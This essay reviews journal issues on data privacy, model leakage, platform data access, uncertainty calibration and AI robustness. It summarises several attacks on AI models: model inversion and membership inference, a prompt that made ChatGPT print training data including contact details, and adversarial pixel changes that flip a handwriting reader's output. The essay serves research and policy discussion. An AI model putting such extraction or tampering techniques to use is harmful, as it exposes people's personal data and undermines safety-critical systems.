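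### Genomes and patients

Medical researchers have strong reasons to want patients' genomes, the most revealing data of all. The breast cancer drug Herceptin greatly helps patients whose tumours overproduce a protein called HER2, and two drugs for colon cancer do little for people with a particular mutation. To find more such links, researchers compare the genomes of patients who respond differently to a treatment. Azencott explains that these comparisons need many patients because a genome has millions of positions where people can differ. A typical study has only thousands of patients, so some differences will match the outcome by chance. The most efficient remedy is for hospitals to pool their genomic data and the clinical records needed to interpret it.

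Leaks of genomic and clinical data are unusually serious. A patient can't replace a leaked genome as they could a credit card, and the genome also reveals things about relatives and may reveal more as science advances. Clinical records can be even more damaging, since they may mention drug use or trauma.

Azencott reviews the technical remedies and finds a drawback in each. With differential privacy, researchers can ask which positions in the genome are most strongly linked to a disease, but they get approximate answers and can ask only questions from a preset list. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but it is several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing, and one standard test on 10,000 patients took half a day. Secure multi-party computation lets hospitals calculate a joint result without showing each other their records, but specialists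 have to design a new version for each task.

Azencott was more hopeful about secure hardware, such as Intel's SGX, which seals off part of a computer's memory. But in August 2018, the month the issue came out, researchers announced an attack called Foreshadow that could read secrets from inside SGX. Intel issued fixes, and other teams then found further attacks. Encryption and secure hardware also don't limit what the final result reveals, so they need to be combined with something like differential privacy.

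Azencott discusses an alternative called "trust not privacy", in which researchers tell volunteers that nobody can guarantee their privacy, and in return keep them informed and give them a say in how their data are used. This is honest, but it does little to protect a volunteer's brother, who shares much of the same DNA and has not agreed to anything. In 2018 there was little evidence of real attacks on genetic data. In 2023 hackers entered about 14,000 accounts at the testing company 23andMe, using reused passwords rather than sophisticated statistics. Through a feature that matches customers with their relatives, they reached information on about 6.9 million people.

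### Whether a trained model is personal data

An organisation that can't share its records may be able to share a model trained on them. Lawyers have usually treated such a model as the organisation's intellectual property, outside data protection law. Veale, Binns and Edwards argue in *Algorithms that remember* (November 2018 issue) that some models are personal data too, because outsiders can recover the training data from them.

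Two kinds of attack can reveal personal data from a trained model. In model inversion, the attacker knows a few facts about someone and uses the model to recover others. Researchers worked out patients' genetic markers this way from a model that chose doses of a blood-thinning drug. Some of the same researchers later rebuilt faces from a face recognition system well enough for skilled workers to pick the person out of a line-up 95% of the time. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether someone was in the training data. That can still do harm if, for example, everyone in the data has dementia.

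The legal argument compares a leaky model to hospital records in which codes have replaced names. The GDPR still treats such records as personal data, even if the hospital keeps the key to the codes elsewhere. The attacker's outside knowledge is like that key. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's top court held that the key and the records need not be in the same hands. So a company that buys a leaky model might be holding personal data even if it could not identify anyone itself.

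If a model counted as personal data, its buyer might have to publish where it came from, which Veale and colleagues would welcome. More awkwardly, a person could demand to be erased, and the developer would have to retrain the model or use "machine unlearning", which barely existed in 2018. On one reading, anybody in the training data could veto all use of the model. Veale and colleagues also find it arbitrary that people's rights should depend on a security flaw, since a model that leaks nothing can still profile people in ways they hate. They offer the idea as an experiment and call it "far from advisable" as a foundation for regulation.

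*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026) reports that attackers can still reconstruct features of training data by repeatedly querying a finished model, and that the risk is greater when the model gives detailed confidence scores. In 2023 researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to print passages from its training data, including people's contact details.

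Regulators at first disagreed about whether AI models contain the personal data they were trained on. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority said that large language models do not store personal data, because training turns text into numerical weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected this as a general rule in December 2024. In its opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, or of getting it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Developers have to document why they think their model meets this test. An authority can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, or even order it to delete the model.

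That is close to what Veale and colleagues had argued, but a model that passes the test still falls outside the GDPR, which they disliked. The Board set no number for "insignificant", so a developer who used differential privacy could prove that ε was 2 and still not know whether that was low enough. This is the mismatch Nissim and Wood complained of.

The legal definition of personal data may now be narrowing. In September 2025 the EU's top court held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR. Under that approach, the buyer of a model that leaks its training data would have a better defence than *Breyer* seemed to allow.

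### Who controls the data

Companies hold much of the data that researchers would need to check what is happening in public life. Marco Bastos and Dan Mercea ran into this problem while studying Twitter during the 2016 Brexit referendum. They became interested in bots only after noticing that over 5% of the accounts using referendum hashtags had vanished after the vote. They identified 13,493 of these that behaved like automated accounts. According to City St George's, the university where they did the work, these accounts had tweeted in the two weeks before and after the referendum.

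Bastos and Mercea (2018), in *The Public Accountability of Social Platforms*, look back on their study of Twitter bots, which traced how messages spread between users, and on the reaction to it. The bots could set off small and medium-sized chains of retweets in a fraction of the time ordinary users took. But they made up a minor part of the conversation, and the study found no evidence that they had substantially changed the debate. More than 250 news articles covered the study, and much of the public alarm went well beyond its findings. Bastos and Mercea suspected that accounts run by people, such as those of Russia's Internet Research Agency, mattered more than bots.

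Identifying bots was also uncertain. At least two of the 13,493 accounts classified as bots were real people, one of them the right-wing provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos. Twitter later said it had removed 71% of the accounts for breaking its spam rules, which supports the classification but does not prove that software ran them. A missing account is not strong evidence of a bot either. digitalpolicy.ie's *Data Access and Disinformation* reports that 20% of all the accounts that tweeted about the referendum are no longer active, and that Twitter had blocked only a fifth of those.

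Bastos and Mercea could do the study only because Twitter let outsiders collect public posts through its software interface, whereas Facebook shared almost nothing. They complained that platforms treated users' posts as company property while denying responsibility for them, and asked for public interfaces that researchers could use. Their own work also shows a drawback of openness, because they quoted tweets that users had since deleted, which Twitter's rules forbade. They judged that the public interest came first, and quoted only posts that other users had shared at least 500 times.

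Access then got worse, and repeating the Brexit study today would probably require legal help or a large grant. Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023 and began charging prices few universities could afford. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a library for approved researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data, and since October 2025 researchers can also apply through national regulators for platforms' internal data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up a scheme for research into online safety.

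People have no say in how satellite images of them are used. Aid agencies need to know how many people live in a refugee settlement, and analysts estimate this by counting shelters in the images, which can take days. Quinn, Nyhan and colleagues (2018), in *Humanitarian applications of machine learning with remote-sensing data*, tried to automate the counting. They used 13 sets of images of settlements in South Sudan, Nigeria and Iraq, and traced the outlines of 87,137 structures by hand. They trained a neural network called Mask R-CNN, which finds objects in a picture and marks their shapes. To imitate a new emergency, they ran each test on a settlement that was not in the training data.

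Quinn and colleagues scored the network by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the network finds most of the structures and raises few false alarms. The mean was 0.75, and it rose only to 0.78 when they also trained the network on half of the new settlement and tested it on the other half. Scores varied widely between settlements. The network scored 0.93 in one Iraqi camp without any local training, but 0.39 in Wau, South Sudan, which had nearly 40,000 structures per square kilometre. It could not separate shelters that touched each other. A makeshift shelter may be only six pixels wide. An analyst can spend longer deleting false detections than counting from scratch. Quinn and colleagues therefore recommend that the software assist analysts, not replace them.

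The network can scan a square kilometre in about 18 seconds, so frequent updates would be easy if agencies had the pictures. But private companies own many of the sharpest satellites and photograph places on request, and the latest detailed image of a remote area may be years old. The maps also carry a risk that anonymising cannot remove, because they show where a vulnerable group lives even though they name nobody. An armed force could use them as readily as an aid agency. Differential privacy would not help, because hiding any one shelter would still leave the settlement visible.

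Slava Mikhaylov and colleagues argued in the 2018 issue that governments need universities and companies to bring AI into public services, and that such partnerships are popular but hard to manage. In one such partnership, which Olhede and Wolfe mention, a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, gave health service records to Google's DeepMind to test an app for detecting kidney injury. In 2017 the data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not properly told the patients. Cat Drew's paper offers a way to catch such mistakes early. Drew applied a method called service design in four government projects. A team using it studies the people a service will affect and tries out rough versions with them. If the Royal Free had tried out its plan with a few dozen patients, it would probably have heard the regulator's objection before it handed over the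 records. As Olhede and Wolfe summarise it, Drew's paper also stresses that a project has to demonstrate its value to the public.

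## How far an algorithm's results can be trusted

Researchers with access to millions of health records can still draw wrong conclusions from them. Different teams have studied the same question in the same data and published opposite answers. In *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018) attribute such problems to the way researchers work. Each team designs its own study, answers one question, and is more likely to publish if it finds an effect. Schuemie and colleagues collected 59,196 estimates from the abstracts of 24,027 papers and found that more than 80% were statistically significant, with a sharp cutoff at the usual threshold for significance. Researchers' choice of promising questions could explain the high share of significant results, but not the cutoff.

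### Testing a method on questions with known answers

Schuemie and colleagues proposed answering thousands of questions with one fixed method and publishing every result. They compared 17 treatments for depression, mostly drugs, on 22 outcomes such as stroke and nausea, which gives 17 × 16 × 22 = 5,984 questions if treatment A against B and B against A are counted separately. They used four US insurance databases, the largest covering 131 million people, and left out comparisons with fewer than 2,500 patients on either treatment. They estimated 17,718 hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 1.5 means that, at any given time, patients on the first treatment have a 50% higher risk of the outcome than patients on the second.

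Doctors don't assign treatments at random, so patients given one treatment may already differ from those given the other. The method uses tens of thousands of recorded details, such as age, diagnoses and earlier prescriptions, to estimate each patient's probability of getting one treatment rather than the other. It then sorts patients into ten groups with similar probabilities and compares the treatments within each group, but this can balance only the characteristics that are in the records.

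To measure the bias that remained, the researchers added questions whose answers they already knew. They chose 52 negative controls, which are outcomes, such as an ingrown nail, that no depression treatment should cause. The true hazard ratio for each is 1, so an estimate of 1.3 for ingrown nails must come from chance or bias, and a pattern of such errors across many controls points to bias. Real examples of known harms are scarce, and doctors who know about a risk act to prevent it, so the researchers made synthetic positive controls by adding simulated cases to the negative controls until the true ratio was 1.5, 2 or 4.

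A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. How often it really does is called its coverage, and on the controls the coverage fell short. The researchers corrected this by treating the bias as a second source of error. In the simplest version, suppose that on a logarithmic scale the bias across the controls averages m and varies with standard deviation s. For a new hazard ratio h with standard error e, the calibrated interval is

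log h − m ± 1.96 × √(e² + s²)

The paper's worked example compares the risk of stroke in 118,180 new users of the antidepressant duloxetine with that in 152,298 new users of another antidepressant, sertraline. The hazard ratio was 1.13 (interval 0.81 to 1.61) before calibration and 1.11 (0.77 to 1.62) after it, so either drug could still be the riskier one. These figures imply an average bias of only about 2%, with a spread of about 7%, so most of the uncertainty came from chance.

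Calibration made more difference to agreement between databases. All four databases had enough patients to answer 2,570 questions. For 83% of these, the answers showed little disagreement beyond chance after calibration, up from 58% before. Some of that improvement is automatic, because wider intervals make any two answers look more compatible. But if the original intervals were too narrow, as the controls suggested, they had made the databases appear to disagree more than they did.

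The results matched four of five findings from clinical trials, including that sertraline causes more diarrhoea than its rivals. The exception was bupropion, which caused fewer sexual problems than similar drugs in trials but appeared to cause more in three of the databases. In one, the calibrated hazard ratio for reduced libido against sertraline was 1.43, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.89. This is probably because doctors prefer bupropion for patients who already have sexual problems or worry about them, and insurance records seldom mention this. The controls could not reveal the bias because they were conditions, such as ingrown nails, that don't influence the choice of antidepressant.

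Schuemie and colleagues also chose not to correct for the number of questions. If none of the treatments differed, about 5% of the 17,718 results, or nearly 900, would still look significant. Anyone who searches the results for striking ones has to allow for these false positives, but at least the full list is public.

In *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) tested the method on simulated patients, for whom they knew the true effect. They ran 500 simulations of 50,000 patients for each kind of bias. Calibration improved coverage (how often the interval around an estimate contains the true effect) in most cases, and helped most when the bias came from something missing from the records. But it did not consistently move the estimate itself closer to the truth, and it helped only a little when the controls were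 unsuitable.

In 2020 George Hripcsak and colleagues used the same approach to compare two blood pressure drugs, chlorthalidone and hydrochlorothiazide. They found a hazard ratio of 1.00, meaning no difference in risk, although many doctors thought chlorthalidone protected the heart better. They also found more cases of low potassium on chlorthalidone. A randomised trial of more than 13,000 US veterans provided a harder test two years later, and found a hazard ratio of 1.04 and again more low potassium. This is only one success, and doctors' reasons for choosing a drug probably distorted the results less here than with bupropion.

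### Conformal prediction

A calibrated hazard ratio describes an average over many patients, but a doctor using a diagnostic model also wants to know how far to trust its answer for one patient. The 2026 issue "Advancing uncertainty quantification in AI systems" is mostly about conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. In *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, Nguyen, Barber and colleagues recommend the method for black-box models because it needs only their outputs. Two of the issue's editors, Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vovk, helped to develop conformal prediction, so the issue is not a neutral comparison with other methods.

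Suppose a model uses a photograph of skin to estimate the probability of each possible diagnosis. A hospital tests it on 99 patients whose diagnoses are known and whose photographs were not used to train it. Each patient's error score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The hospital wants to give each new patient a list of diagnoses that includes the correct one 90% of the time, so it uses the 90th smallest score as its cut-off. If that score is 0.85, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. The list might be "melanoma or harmless mole".

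This works because the new patient brings the number of scores to 100. If she is like the others, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest. Even with a bad model, the lists contain the truth 90% of the time, but they may be too long to be useful.

The 90% holds only if she is like the other patients. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that putting the 100 patients in a different order would not change the probabilities. If the hospital buys a new camera or starts treating a different population, the 90% no longer holds. *The Washington Post* has used conformal prediction on election nights to estimate the votes still to come, but places that report early may not resemble those that report late.

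Schuemie's method needs a similar assumption, that the biases in the controls and in the real question come from the same distribution. This is harder to defend, because nobody drew stroke and ingrown nails at random from some collection of outcomes, and the true hazard ratio for stroke may never be known. A hospital, by contrast, can pick its 99 patients at random and later check whether the new patients' diagnoses were on their lists.

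Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over everyone. If four-fifths of patients have light skin and one-fifth have dark skin, a model could be right for 95% of the first group and 70% of the second and still average 90%. The hospital could calibrate each group separately if it had enough patients. But mathematicians have proved that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every possible individual without stronger assumptions.

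Train delay forecasts show why models need calibration. *Simulation-Driven Railway Delay Prediction* (2025) describes a model trained on more than three million Belgian train movements. Its ranges should have contained the actual delay 80% of the time, but did so only about 70% of the time. In the 2026 issue, Luo and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the same kind of forecast. Delays spread from one train to the next and change with the weather, so exchangeability is doubtful. One remedy, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, is to widen the ranges after each miss and narrow them after each success. This keeps the long-run success rate close to the target even when conditions change, but helps little immediately after a sudden change, such as on the first day of a snowstorm.

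Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to other kinds of error. Suppose a model may decline to answer when its confidence is low, and the user wants at most 10% of the answers it gives to be wrong. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers that error rate, but can raise it by discarding correct answers. The earlier proof does not cover such cases. Angelopoulos shows that a guarantee is still possible if adding or removing one calibration case would barely change the error. A less stable procedure needs a larger safety margin.

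Angelopoulos tried this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 1,000 calibration images. Adding a safety margin raised the model's accuracy on the images it answered from just below the 90% target to just above it. The estimated margin was only 0.6 percentage points.

Another experiment used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending and informs bail decisions in Broward County, Florida. Its errors differ by race. Using 1,000 of 6,787 records, Angelopoulos adjusted the scores so that on average they were neither too high nor too low for Black, white and Hispanic people, and for men and women. The guarantee covers each of these groups but not combinations such as Black women. It also assumes the reoffending records are accurate, but as with the Durham tool, those records partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

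Explanations of a model's decisions can be uncertain too. *Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that account for this uncertainty, and the guest editors say the survey reveals gaps in how researchers evaluate those methods. The uncertainty matters because courts and lawmakers have been creating rights to an explanation. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed her score, when a slightly different version of the model would have given a different reason.

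### Safety, security and robustness

Conformal prediction does not protect against deliberate tampering with the input, because a doctored case does not resemble the calibration cases. The 2026 issue "Safe, secure and robust AI for safety-critical systems" covers such tampering. Higham, one of its editors, defines a safe system as one that reliably does what its users need, a secure system as one that withstands malicious or accidental disturbances to its input, and a robust system as one that copes when its surroundings or data change. A driverless car might meet all its makers' requirements for dry roads and still fail in snow, or misread a road sign that someone has covered with stickers.

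Higham's example is a scan of the handwritten sentence "A robot may not injure a human being". He and his colleagues changed the pixels so slightly that the scan looked the same to a person, but a state-of-the-art system read "not" as "now". Such an input is called an adversarial example. According to Higham (2025), researchers have studied such attacks for more than a decade, and all AI classifiers still seem vulnerable.

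Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues published a simplified case in 2018 that helps explain why. A classifier has one strong clue, which is right 90% of the time and which small changes can't reverse. It also has thousands of weak clues, such as faint patterns spread across an image. Each is barely better than a coin toss, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who moves every weak clue very slightly can reverse that average. If a classifier in this setting is wrong on a fraction d of ordinary cases, it can be right on at most a fraction 9d of attacked ones. So a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary cases drops to 9% or less under attack, while one that uses only the strong clue gets 90% on both, and the designer has to choose between higher ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack.

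Real images are more complicated, but theorists have found related limits elsewhere. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites results showing that a model cannot resist every permitted change to its input and also stay highly accurate. Training on adversarial examples helps but takes much more computation, and a defence against one type of attack sometimes makes another type easier. A law that required models never to make an error on a doctored input would therefore effectively ban them. A regulator could more sensibly require a low error rate against a stated set of attacks, and update the set as new ones appear.

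The issue combines theoretical work on such limits with tests of current systems in areas that include driving, weather forecasting, chest X-rays and age verification. In one article, technologists at Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, argue that developers should make users' safety central to design from the start. This could apply, for example, to the age checks that British law has required of pornography sites since July 2025. Software that estimates age from a face will sometimes mistake a 16-year-old for a 19-year-old. A developer could plan for such errors by designing the service to ask for proof of age from anyone the software estimates to be 25 or under, rather than relying only on a more accurate model.

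### Ability and reliability

An earlier issue, on complexity science and law, included "GPT-4 passes the bar exam" (2024) by Daniel Katz and colleagues. OpenAI's model passed comfortably, scoring about 297 out of 400 on the exam that most American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI had put that score near the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez later pointed out that this compared GPT-4 with candidates at a sitting where many had failed before, and he estimated that it ranked at the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. Models have improved greatly since, but passing the exam was never evidence that a model's legal work was dependable. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim that cited 18 non-existent cases out of 45, after the claimant had used AI tools for research.

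In her opinion piece for the safety issue, *Is it Safe to Deploy AI in Safety-Critical Systems?*, the mathematician Tamara Kolda describes even the largest language models as "functions that cannot think, understand, reason, or have intent". In an example that Higham reproduces, ChatGPT was asked for a clock showing 2:40 and drew one showing 10:10, the time on most clocks in online pictures.

Kolda is right that a trained model is a mathematical function that calculates an output from an input and some random numbers, but that doesn't mean it can't reason. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that newer models do reason, because they work through a problem in steps and use each step to improve the next. The disagreement is partly about words, but the choice of words has practical effects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses critics who think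 it is dangerous to credit machines with even limited knowledge, because people then misjudge what the machines can't do. Denying that machines reason can also mislead people, by making them underestimate what the machines can do.

Mathematics is a good place to test how far an algorithm's results can be trusted. Kolda is one of eleven mathematicians behind First Proof, a project that sets research problems for AI systems and forbids mathematical help from people. According to the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested which strategies the model should try again, which made it harder to tell how much the model had done alone.

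The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, had already given a clearer result. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of its six problems within the contestants' time limit, enough for a gold medal, which about a tenth of contestants win.

A clock-style explanation doesn't work here, because the problems were new and had no solutions online to copy. Whatever one calls the process, it produced complete and correct proofs. If Kolda's description is taken as a forecast of what such functions can achieve, this result is strong evidence against it.

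Five correct proofs are weak evidence of how often the model that produced them is wrong. Higham cites the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians warn that AI produces plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. One remedy is a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. A proof that passes is sound however many times the model failed first, provided that someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original question. Hospitals have no program that can reject wrong diagnoses from chest X-rays, so they need to know a model's error rate on patients like their own.
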